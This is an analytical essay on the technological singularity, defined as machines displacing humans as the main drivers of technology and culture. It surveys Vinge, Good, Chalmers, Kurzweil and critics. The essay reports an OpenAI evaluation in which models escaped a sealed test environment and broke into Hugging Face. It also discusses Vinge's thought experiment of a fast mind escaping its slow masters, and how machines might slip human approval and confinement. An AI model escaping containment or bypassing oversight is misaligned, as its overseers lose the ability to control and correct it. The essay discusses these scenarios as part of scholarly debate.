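# The Technological Singularity as a Change in Who Drives Technology and Culture

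## What the definition says and how it differs from other meanings of "singularity"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point in history, usually caused by advanced artificial intelligence (AI), after which human affairs would no longer follow familiar patterns. Mathematicians, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed it since the 1950s without agreeing on what would change. Many define it by the speed of progress. Others define it as a limit on how far ahead people can foresee, or as a chain of machines that design better machines. It has also been defined as the moment when human minds stop being the main agent of technological and cultural change.

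Technological and cultural change, or techno-cultural change for short, covers tools, knowledge, institutions, art, customs and anything else passed on by learning rather than by genes. A new vaccine counts, and so does a new tax or a new way of greeting strangers. An agent of change is whatever produces new ideas and techniques, selects among them and sets their direction. An agent need not be conscious or want anything. Natural selection, which has no mind, is the agent behind the shapes of wings and beaks. The main agent need not act alone. People have used oxen, printing presses and calculators to change their world while remaining the main agent. After a singularity of this kind, they could still invent, compose and legislate, but they would no longer account for most of the change. The handover is the passing of the main role from human minds to machines. It could take an afternoon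 or a century, though the word "moment" in the definition fits an afternoon better.

Two other terms, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, come up constantly in this debate. AGI is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people can. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel preferred this term to "strong AI", which the philosopher John Searle had used in another sense, and to "human-level AI". According to CogSci Summaries, he rejected "human-level AI" because the human level is hard to define and humans may not have the smartest minds. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field. This wording follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, which appears in Danaylov's (2012) collection *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity*. Bostrom left open whether such an intellect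 would be a computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious.

The definition by agent uses neither term. AGI might exist for years while people still directed research and everything else. Machines with odd gaps in their abilities might also do most of the world's inventing before anyone agreed to call them AGI.

### The precedent: natural selection and thought

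The idea that the main agent of change can itself change rests on a comparison that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) made in *Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium. Vinge wrote that animals do solve problems and come up with new behaviour, but that this often happens only at the speed of natural selection. In natural selection "the world acts as its own simulator", meaning that the only way to find out whether a design works is to build it and see whether it survives. Humans can test ideas in their heads, for example by imagining whether a log across a stream would break under their weight. This lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. Vinge then supposed that machines could run such trials much faster still, and he expected this to bring a break with the human past as deep as the one between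 humans and other animals.

Researchers who study human evolution have described the earlier change of driver in their own terms. The National Humanities Center's *Contemplating Singularity* (2009) presents the work of Terrence Deacon and Merlin Donald on symbolic language as an account of a "human singularity". Speech required changes in anatomy and in the brain, but according to Deacon, the crucial driver of those changes was outside the brain, in cultural evolution. The economist Timothy Waring and the biologist Zachary Wood go further, arguing that human evolution involves a transition in inheritance from DNA to cultural signals, and that this transition is turning human groups into a new level of biological individual. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how far it has progressed.

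The precedent shows that a main agent can lose its place to something it produced, since natural selection made the brains that now outpace it. Natural selection did not stop when this happened. Genes still build every brain, and human thought would end without them, but nobody explains the spread of the printing press by genetics. The earlier change was also slow and had no clear date, so it doesn't support the idea of a sudden handover.

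The analogy is imperfect in an important way, because human minds, unlike natural selection, can foresee their successor. Vinge thought that competition between nations and firms would make the singularity inevitable if it was possible at all, but added that people, as "the initiators", have some freedom to set the initial conditions. The analogy also rests on a single case, though Vinge fairly called it the best available.

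### Acceleration, unpredictability and explosion

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which his colleague Stanislaw Ulam reported in a 1958 tribute. In a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, von Neumann said that history seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. There is an acceleration and a break in this remark, but nothing about machines taking over. Vinge noticed this and thought von Neumann seemed to have normal progress in mind. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

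Later writers interpreted the idea in several ways. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky grouped these interpretations into three schools, each with a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

The school of accelerating change holds that technological progress speeds up further progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In its strong form, it holds that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, which forecasters can use to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical critique of such forecasting, finds an early example in the "Law of Acceleration" that Adams proposed in 1904, based on the doubling rate of coal extraction. The school's best-known member, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects people to merge with their machines. In 2005 he defined the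 singularity as a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Philosophy Portal's *Technological Singularity as Idea* quotes a passage in which he calls it "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth". The mathematical image is the curve of 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero, though Kurzweil concedes that real growth rates stay finite.

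The second school, which Yudkowsky named the event horizon after the boundary of a black hole, focuses on the limit to prediction. Vinge's evidence was that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, felt "an opaque wall across the future" moving closer. They had once been able to set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now even their interplanetary ones seemed to belong to a world after humans. The argument for the strong claim is that anyone who could predict the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue could play chess as well as Deep Blue, and by the same reasoning only a mind equal to a superhuman intelligence could predict what it would do. This argument does not rule out predicting outcomes, since a weak player who cannot foresee Deep Blue's moves can still be quite confident that it will win.

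The third school is about the intelligence explosion, a process in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones, so that their ability rises very fast. The statistician I. J. Good described this process in 1965.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people, assumes that the future after that arrival is predictable and that progress won't outpace the old curve.

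The philosopher Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term: accelerating change, self-improving technology, the intelligence explosion, the emergence of superintelligence, the prediction horizon, a phase transition to new forms of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, the inflexion point at which growth begins to slow, and infinite progress in finite time. Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) introduces the term with the last meaning, which Sandberg says few if any people find plausible. Sandberg also reduces the nine to much the same three groups as Yudkowsky. The handover is not listed separately, but it fits best under phase transition, for which one of Sandberg's examples is humanity giving way to posthuman or artificial intelligences.

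Of the definitions in Danaylov's collection, the closest to a change in who drives technology and culture is by John Smart, a futurist who studies accelerating change. Smart expected that in some 20 to 140 years technology would become "fully autonomous in its self-development", surpass humans in mental complexity, or improve itself at what would look to people like infinite speed. If one of these happened first, he expected the others to follow soon. Only the phrase about autonomy concerns who drives development. *What is the Singularity?* (Smart, 2001) gives a version without that phrase, which defines the singularity purely by the rate of change.

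Even Smart's later wording differs slightly from this definition. "Fully autonomous" is a stricter condition than "main". If machines produced and steered nine tenths of new technology and people the rest, machines would have the main role, but technology would not be fully autonomous. Smart's condition is looser in another respect, because technology could develop itself while people still controlled law, art and custom.

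Smart's view also raises the question of whether human minds were ever the main agent. An essay on the site of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) quotes Smart as holding that human intent directs the development of technology "only secondarily". The essay replies that moment-by-moment compromises among the people with a stake in technology determine its course, which makes it a human affair even though no individual intends the outcome. Similarly, the blogger blakeelias argues in *there is no singularity* that society as a whole creates technology, and that most individuals influence society much less than it influences them. Human minds were still the main agent, provided that agency does not require a plan. Nobody designed the English language, but only human minds coined its words, took some of them up and let others drop. The definition therefore has to refer to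 many minds working through a shared culture. A handover would be a loss for them collectively, though an individual who never controlled technology might not notice any difference.

Yudkowsky objects to new definitions of the singularity in general because a school of thought needs premises and conclusions, which a definition alone does not provide. Defining the singularity as the point where growth is fastest, for instance, does not explain why that point should matter. His objection also applies to the definition by agent, which does not establish that a handover will happen, or that it would be quick or bad. Those claims need separate arguments. People who accept the definition can still hold that machines will take over invention by improving themselves, that people and machines will become the agent together, that AI will remain a tool of human culture, or that human influence will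 gradually disappear.

### Why pace and agent are separate matters

Most writers who consider who drives progress also tie the singularity to speed. Michael Anissimov, another author in Danaylov's collection, centres the singularity on "greater-than-human intelligence accelerating progress" and explicitly excludes human-driven progress. The futurist David Wood, in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, requires a radical discontinuity that is triggered by comprehensively superhuman AI, lasts a decade at most and has an outcome that is practically impossible to foresee. A handover that took sixty years would not meet his definition.

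Suppose first that nobody ever builds a thinking machine, but the human population keeps growing and every generation of inventors has more to build on. A growth model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg sets out, describes such a world. Technology A grows in proportion both to the number of people L and to the technology that already exists:

A′ = B·L·A, where B is a constant.

Output is proportional to (A·L)^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1, and output per head stays at subsistence level, so every gain feeds more people. For output per head to stay fixed, population must grow (1−α)/α times as fast as technology in percentage terms. Substituting the first equation gives

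L′ = [B(1−α)/α]·L².

A quantity whose growth rate is proportional to its square eventually grows faster than any exponential and reaches infinity in a finite time. That time is 1/(c·L₀), where c is the bracket and L₀ is the starting population. No real population could become infinite, and Sandberg notes that the human population stopped following this kind of curve in the 1970s. That hardly matters here, because the model's growth is explosive even though human minds are the only agent throughout.

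Now suppose the reverse, that machines do the inventing but nothing speeds up. In the model Sandberg calls "linear takeover", human intelligence stays constant at X while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate, Y(t) = a + bt. Machines overtake humans at t = (X − a)/b and keep improving at the same rate. (The crossing could still surprise people, because they distinguish levels of ability much better near their own level than far below it.) Overtaking humans in ability is not yet a handover, since more able machines may sit idle or take orders. But suppose machines also come to run the laboratories, studios and ministries, while drug trials, construction and persuading people take as long as they do now. New medicines and songs would arrive at today's rate, and an observer would notice the change only by asking whose ideas they were.

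The four meanings sort the two worlds differently:

| Meaning of "singularity" | People alone, explosive progress | Machines in the lead, today's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Yes | No |
| Limit to prediction | Not on Vinge's version, which needs superhuman intelligence | Yes, if the machines are far more intelligent than people |
| Intelligence explosion | No | No |
| Handover of the main role | No | Yes |

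Faster progress and a change in who drives it may still go together in practice. Vinge expected progress to become much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drove it. That is a reasonable prediction, but evidence could overturn it, and writing it into the definition makes it impossible to test. It also encourages people to judge who has the main role from growth rates, when growth could be fast in a decade of heavy AI use while people still have that role, or flat after they have lost it.

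### Three tests of who the main agent is

If speed does not settle who the main agent is, there are at least three other ways to tell, each based on a different part of what it means to be an agent.

The labour test is based on who does most of the work, such as having ideas, running experiments, and writing code and songs. It is the easiest test to apply, but also the one that most easily gives a wrong answer. Computers have done nearly all of the world's arithmetic for decades, yet no one regards them as the main agent of engineering. The test also lacks a good unit for measuring work. A machine that generates a million candidate molecules has done more than the chemist who requested them if we count molecules, but perhaps less if we count insights.

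The removal test is a thought experiment in which all people disappear and we consider whether techno-cultural change would continue. In a world whose most advanced machines are looms and printing presses, it would stop at once. At the other extreme, the superintelligence that the philosopher Cadell Last imagines in Philosophy Portal's history of the idea no longer needs humans to improve itself. But the test shows whether humans are indispensable, which is slightly different from whether they are the main agent. Physics research would stop without farmers, but farmers are not its main agents. Similarly, human culture would end within a lifetime without genes, so if the removal test were decisive, minds would not count as having taken over from natural selection.

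The remaining test, the direction test, depends on who chooses the goals and who selects among the results. It fits the meaning of "agent" most closely, since selecting and setting a direction are two of the three things an agent of change does. It also explains why the calculator never counted as an agent of change, since it neither chose goals nor selected among results.

Whether the singularity has begun can depend on the definition and the test used, as a dispute in the summer of 2026 shows. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast in July that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported similar statements by Elon Musk and by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who placed humanity in the "foothills". Axios took the singularity to be the moment when machines begin accelerating their own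 evolution. It reported that AI models were beginning to automate research, but that humans still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Altman's claim may therefore be defensible if "singularity" refers to a feedback loop that has begun. If the word refers to the main agent, his claim fails the direction test, and the need for human oversight also counts against it on the removal test.

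Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter answered Altman in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They argue, in part, that a model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs, so it learns nothing from what it does, and that every improvement still comes from a training or engineering loop that people start. They also reject the idea of machines "surpassing" people, because they see no single scale of intelligence on which to compare the two. These objections address a singularity of self-improving, superhuman minds, and they are weaker against a definition based on who leads technological and cultural change. That lead could pass from people to AI through a series of fixed models, each designing the next, and we can identify who holds it without ranking minds on a common scale.

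Their other argument, that AI systems "act on goals we hand them", does concern the agent. Even a system that works through a long task step by step needs its goal stored outside the model and fed back in at every cycle. This is a strong point about where tasks come from, but it leaves much open about direction. Riemer and Peter's own example is an OpenAI security evaluation in which models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People had set the goal of solving the test, but the models found a route that nobody had asked for. Whoever sets a narrow goal settles nearly everything, but with a goal as broad as "design better chips" or "reduce crime", most of the choices that shape the outcome are about how to reach it.

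The tests can therefore disagree, even in realistic cases. If machines in a laboratory have the ideas and run the experiments while a few people pick the questions and decide what to publish, the main agent is the machines by labour and the people by direction. If the machines also picked the questions but still relied on human crews to run the power stations and chip factories, only the removal test would favour the people, and it would be strange to say that the crews were leading science. Machines might also be able to carry on without people but in fact take their goals from them. The removal test would then favour the machines because they could continue if people disappeared, even though people were still in charge.

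The answers may also differ by field. A theorem is finished once a person or a machine has proved it, but a custom or a style of music becomes part of a culture only if people adopt it, so people help select what enters the culture even if they produce little of it.

The hardest cases are those in which people keep the formal power to choose but lose the ability to use it. A committee might approve every research programme a machine proposes because its members can no longer follow the reasons and earlier programmes turned out well. Whether the committee is really selecting the programmes depends on whether any member could tell a bad proposal from a good one, and whether a refusal would stop the programme.

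## The view that machines will take over invention by improving themselves

In one account, people could lose the main role in driving technology and culture once machines surpass them at a single skill, designing machines. Each machine can then design a better successor, and people no longer take part in the design. The fear that machines might displace people is older than this account.

In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, Samuel Butler wrote that we are "creating our own successors". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that evolved much faster than animals or plants. In his account, usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. People therefore bred the machines, and Butler expected this to continue unless machines one day grew reproductive organs of a kind he could hardly imagine. The machines in his letter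 invent nothing and gain supremacy because more and more people spend their lives tending them.

In *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture of about 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes his view that machine thinking, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Turing referred his audience to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had reworked his newspaper letter. Turing's machines overtake people by learning, and in this passage they do not yet build one another.

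### Good's argument

I. J. Good, the statistician who described the intelligence explosion, had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one. At that point an "explosion" would occur, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. His better-known version, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), takes only a few lines:

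1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, so there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Step 3 follows almost directly from the definition, which already includes skill at design, but it needs one small added assumption. A machine that is better than people at design can make something better than anything people can make, while Good's argument requires it to make something better than itself. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, assumes that people designed the first such machine. That machine is then one of the things people can make, so it can design something better than itself.

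The repair depends on whether "people" means individuals or people working together. Good compared his machine with any one person, but thousands of engineers would build such a machine, using tools and theories from earlier generations. It could outthink each of them and still be a worse designer than all of them together. Making many copies of it would probably remove the difficulty, though the argument then depends on the machines being able to cooperate as well as think.

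The argument depends on step 4, which requires each machine to improve on the last by enough for the gains to add up. The definition doesn't guarantee this. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no argument about the size of the improvements.

Good was more careful about how the process might start. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, because there was already an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build it could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He also considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. He replied that the machine could keep adding equipment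 to itself until it was unrecognizable. Good (1962) had already suggested that a "selfish" machine could simply grow larger. This is a fair answer to the question of motive, but it assumes that adding equipment makes a machine more intelligent.

### Chalmers's premises

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, turned Good's few lines into an argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues from AI to AI+ to AI++, with each step conditional on the absence of "defeaters".

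Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise, which is that there will be AI. First, if the brain is a machine, engineers should eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce what it does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. The premise therefore depends on the brain working mechanically, or at least in some way that engineers can reproduce, and on evolution not having relied on enormous luck. It doesn't require machines to be conscious, because Chalmers measures intelligence here by behaviour alone.

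According to the extension premise, AI will soon lead to AI+. Whether it does depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction produces human-level minds, but it is not extendible in any obvious way, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a perfect copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning and artificial evolution look extendible, since people can improve the algorithm or run it for longer. The premise would fail if intelligence could not go much beyond the human level, or if humans could not build anything that did. Chalmers finds neither very plausible, and says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper limit.

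The amplification premise, from AI+ to AI++, restates Good's fourth step. Suppose people have design ability G₀ and build a machine with δ times as much, where δ is greater than 1. If the ability to create good designers rises at least in proportion to design ability itself, this machine can build one that is δ times better again. After n generations,

Gₙ ≥ δⁿ·G₀.

If each generation of machines improves on the last by 10 per cent, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 generations, or 12 if the rate is 50 per cent. Chalmers calls the assumption behind this constant rate the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial one in the argument. If each gain were only half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), the total improvement would level off at about 21 per cent.

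Chalmers defends the thesis with the example of Turing, whose ability as a designer was not far above the average person's on the scale of possible minds. Yet Turing designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. A single example is weak evidence, and the longer human record points to culture and technology as the causes of progress. In *Satori Before Singularity*, a reply to Chalmers, Shanahan (2012) notes that people have gone from the Stone Age to sending robots to Mars with little sign of genetic change in their brains. The ability to design may therefore depend less on raw intelligence than the thesis supposes.

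The same record also supports the view that machines will take over invention, because it suggests that they could do so without being cleverer than people. Shanahan imagines human-level AIs living at very high speed in a virtual world with no shortage of basic resources. A large enough society of them could build its own cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that exceeds what any one member could work out alone. That society could surpass human science even if no member were cleverer than Turing.

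The remaining condition is the absence of defeaters, which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further ones. Examples include wars, shortages of energy or money, bans, and lack of interest. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely obstacle. People might decline to build AI+, or AI+ might see no advantage in creating systems more intelligent than itself. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that the US government would probably not try to prevent AI+, since a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power built it first. A single AI+ that greatly valued having better successors might be enough to keep the sequence going, unless other machines were already able to restrain it.

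The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for the IEET after hearing Chalmers speak, complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, but in terms of intelligence, which may not be one measurable thing. He therefore gives a second version of the argument that does not rely on intelligence. It requires some capacity, such as programming ability, that makes its possessor better at creating systems with more of that capacity. It also requires that the abilities people care about grow along with it. This version is more useful for thinking about a handover because anyone who uses it must say which abilities those are.

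### From faster invention to a new agent

A weak form of self-improvement already exists. Engineers use design software to produce the chips that will run the next design software. This loop has sped up invention for decades, but people still decide what the next chip is for and which layout to keep. In Good's loop, machines make those decisions too. Human ideas shape the first ultraintelligent machine, but its own ideas shape the second, and by the tenth very little of the human contribution may be left. Good accepted this: he thought his theory of the brain would partly explain the first machine's behavior, and he declined to guess what principles its successors would devise.

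A faster pace of invention could also help put machines in charge of it, although how fast invention moves and who drives it are separate by definition. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so the whole infinite series takes four years. Physical limits would cut the series short, but human approval would become a bottleneck well before then. A committee that takes a month to approve each design adds little to a two-year cycle but doubles the length of a one-month cycle, so rivals would gain more from skipping approval as the cycles got shorter.

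Vinge thought that Good had described the runaway process but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence. Such a machine would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, any more than people are "the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". He supported this by imagining a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly. One of their minutes would last the prisoner nearly two years, and given enough of them the prisoner would surely find a way out. This requires only what he called weak superhumanity, an ordinary mind running fast. He used strong superhumanity to mean a better kind of mind, arguing that a dog's mind would not reach human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. He also did not expect built-in rules to control a superhuman machine, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals.

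The comparison with rabbits overlooks people's role in making the machines. Rabbits did not choose human aims or decide which human designs to keep, but people would do both for at least the first few machines. That early influence may or may not matter later, and the comparison assumes it would not.

Vinge also did not think that machines working alone were the only way to greater-than-human intelligence. He named four routes:

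- Computers might become superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks might do so together with their users.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

Any of these routes could set off a runaway increase in intelligence, since a superhuman mind of any origin might create still more intelligent ones. But only the first clearly passes invention to machines. On the second and third, people remain part of whatever does the inventing. The fourth, at least at first, involves no new machine, and the main agent would still be human, though with a different brain.

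### Objections from the 1998 debate

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay, which he thought lacked critical examination (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to each. Good was invited but is not among the thirteen. Anyone could then join two weeks of open debate on an email list.

The philosopher Max More was sure that machines would reach human-level intelligence, but he did not see why they would then quickly surpass it. He argued that people already have human-level intelligence, yet their cognitive scientists have not produced anything smarter. The best answer is Chalmers's idea of an extendible method. Engineers can copy a program, inspect it and change it in ways that nobody can change a brain, so the failure to improve brains is poor evidence about whether programs can be improved.

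Vinge offered doubters of the singularity a better argument than their own, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". In this argument, the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware, so a computer a thousand times faster would bring only three times the gain of one ten times faster. Vinge did not claim it was true, but imagined analysts saying it in 2050 if there had been no singularity and every attempt at a really large system had collapsed for decades. He also named a sign to watch for. If the builders of the most powerful systems kept to deterministic software engineering, he would bet on Murphy, but if they turned to non-deterministic methods closer to biology, the singularity was likely. Developers have since turned to such methods. They train today's large AI models, which are artificial neural networks, on data instead of writing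 out their behaviour rule by rule. Good had expected neural circuitry and learning by reinforcement as early as 1965. Vinge's sign therefore points towards a singularity, though he admitted choosing it by intuition.

Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, raised a different doubt. He expected every singularity to meet a "resistive term", because nothing works perfectly, power and supplies fail, and minds that race ahead must still deal with everybody else to get anything physical done. Max More also thought that a superintelligence would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. Vinge replied to Benford that such beings would plausibly soon have their own infrastructure, but did not explain how they would get it. A better reply is that machines could lead while still depending on people, as physicists depend on farmers. The resistance Benford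 described would slow a handover and give people a way to stop it if they chose to.

Hanson questioned whether superhuman minds would be beyond human understanding. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no abstract thought at all, whereas people have it and should be able to grasp the general nature of much better minds. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He had come to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might go no deeper than a human one, and that its advantage might lie in extraordinary intuition. This concession matters more to a handover of invention than to Vinge's own version of the singularity, because people who can follow a machine's reasons can still judge its proposals. But intuition is the part of thinking that is hardest to explain, so understanding such a machine in general might not help anyone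 check a particular design.

Hanson also questioned the timing in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, a message to the email list. He wrote that most people would accept that machines might transform the world over a billion years, and that the radical part of Vinge's claim was that it would take only a few years. He could find no analysis supporting that timescale. Vinge had relied mainly on his analogy with natural selection, and Hanson's argument was stronger. Hanson also argued that design problems get harder once designers have used up the easy improvements, which is an objection to the intelligence explosion itself as well as to its date. However, neither point rules out machines taking over invention slowly.

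The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned the last step of the argument, from superior intelligence to dominance. He noted that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything, just as Richard Feynman never ran for president. Or they may live alongside people much as people live alongside bacteria, with both having a good claim to be the dominant form of life on Earth. Vinge liked the comparison. He suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, though "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck where people live. This last point is the best reply to Nielsen, because if only the very best machines leave, the ones that stay can still take over invention.

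### Whether inventing brings control

Nielsen's objection would still hold after an intelligence explosion, because Good and Chalmers both reach a conclusion about ability. Chalmers lists some of the capacities that make an explosion matter, among them doing science, creating weapons, taking over the world and being happy. He calls it a substantive question which of these would grow along with the capacity that amplifies itself, and science looks like a better candidate than happiness. Control over what people and machines invent is even harder to infer from a talent for inventing, because much of that control isn't an ability. It depends on who owns the laboratories, whose instructions the machines follow, and whether anyone can reject a design and enforce that decision.

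Good expected machines to do the inventing, but he hoped that someone else would decide what it was for. In 1959 he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1962 he thought it desirable that there eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. His famous remark about the last invention that people need make applies only if the machine is docile enough to explain how to control it.

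Chalmers suggests that people could steer the whole sequence of machines by setting the values of the first ones. A machine that valued scientific progress would naturally build successors that valued it too. People might like the resulting world, but it is not clear that they would still be the main drivers of technology and culture. Giving human beings their appetites did not keep natural selection in that role.

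Vinge's prisoner story comes closest to connecting a machine's ability with its taking control. The story makes it believable that a fast enough mind would escape if it wanted to, but it assumes the wish to escape by making the prisoner a human being. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, also expected superhuman machines before long, but he argued that people could confine them and examine their results before using any. Chalmers considers machines that answer questions and carry out set tasks but have no goals of their own. He doubts that this arrangement would last, because someone would eventually build machines with more autonomy, and commercial or military competition would tempt builders to ignore the constraints. He may well be right, but this is a claim about how firms and governments behave, and no premise about machines that design better machines can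 establish it.

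## The view that people and machines will become the agent together

Two of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, a network joined with its users and a close link between person and computer, keep people as part of whatever does the inventing. Writers who favour these routes expect the main role in techno-cultural change to pass to a mixture of human minds and machines, so people would not hand over that role completely. They disagree about what form the mixture will take. Ray Kurzweil expects it to form inside each person's head, Francis Heylighen and Cadell Last expect a worldwide network, and Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum expect a crowd of different agents that never merge into one.

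### Kurzweil's merger

Kurzweil's merger belongs to the fifth of six epochs into which he divides the history of the universe. Philosophy Portal lists the first four as physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, and technology. In the fifth, which starts with the singularity, technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads into the rest of the universe, which "wakes up". *The singularity of Raymond Kurzweil as a vision of history* describes the scheme as a history of growing information. Kurzweil thinks the process accelerates because each epoch uses the products of the one before. For example, evolution produced brains, which then began to make tools.

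The merger would be physical. Kurzweil expects researchers to scan the brain in ever finer detail, eventually from the inside with nanobots, robots small enough to travel through blood vessels. Engineers would then build working models of the brain's regions and use them to develop implants that extend its abilities. He thinks a gradual conversion, in which the non-biological share of a person's thinking rises over the years, is more likely than a sudden transfer of minds into computers. P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain* quotes a passage in which he names market competition as the main force behind these changes. By the singularity, he writes, "there won't be a distinction between humans and technology", because machines will have become like humans and then gone further.

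The neuroscientist David Linden objected that the spaces inside the brain are too small for nanobots to move through. He also thought Kurzweil had confused data about the brain, which may grow exponentially, with insight into it, which grows much more slowly. If Linden is right, the merger will come late or never. Computers would keep improving without it, and Kurzweil's forecast would become the one in which machines take over invention by themselves. Kurzweil's version of a shared agent therefore requires implants, which have to fit inside a skull and pass clinical trials, to keep up with free-standing machines, which don't.

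### The global brain

Heylighen, a cybernetics researcher in Brussels, holds a version of this view that does not require implants. In an abstract reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, he argues that superhuman intelligence will be spread across all people and artifacts connected by the internet, not contained in a single AI system. He calls this network the global brain. According to *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, it makes decisions, solves problems, learns new connections and discovers new ideas, and no person, organisation or machine controls it.

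One mechanism Heylighen proposes is stigmergy, in which a trace that one agent leaves in a shared place prompts the next agent to act. Ants coordinate this way with scent trails. On the internet, one person posts part of a solution to a programming problem, a stranger corrects it, and a third person builds it into a product without having met either. The problem gets solved even though none of the three may understand the whole. Software can also leave and follow such traces, so AI systems can join this kind of network one at a time without anyone deciding to give them a role.

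Last (2015), in *Human Metasystem Transition (HMST) Theory*, fits the global brain into a longer history. He argues that new information media and energy sources made three past major changes in human organisation possible, and that the internet and renewable energy could together bring about a fourth. He also thinks evolution itself is changing. Last (2014), in *Human Evolution, Life History Theory, and the End of Biological Reproduction*, notes that since the industrial revolution people have put more energy into growth and less into having children. He sees this as the start of a shift towards completely delayed reproduction and longer lives. Other primates went through comparable shifts, but he believes culture alone is driving this one.

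His name for what comes next is technocultural evolution. P2P Foundation's *Global Brain Singularity* summarises his book on the subject, in which humans are "biocultural" agents, shaped by genes and culture together, who are trying to create a new and independent domain of evolution in technology and culture. Last's *Big Historical Foundations for Deep Future Speculations* (2017) adds the theory of atechnogenesis, which concerns the possible birth of technological life. The word echoes abiogenesis, the origin of living things from chemistry that was not alive. (The term also circulates in another sense. P2P Foundation's *Atechnogenesis* applies it to the passage from a world without technology to a world with it, and dates that to the first members of the genus *Homo*.)

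The word "independent" fits awkwardly with the view that people and technology will form a partnership. If technological life became as independent of people as animals are of the chemistry of the early oceans, people would be its ancestors and no longer part of the agent. The analogy with the origin of life can also be read to mean that people would remain part of the global brain, as molecules remain part of living cells. But molecules don't choose what a cell does, so people in that position would be indispensable to the global brain without leading it.

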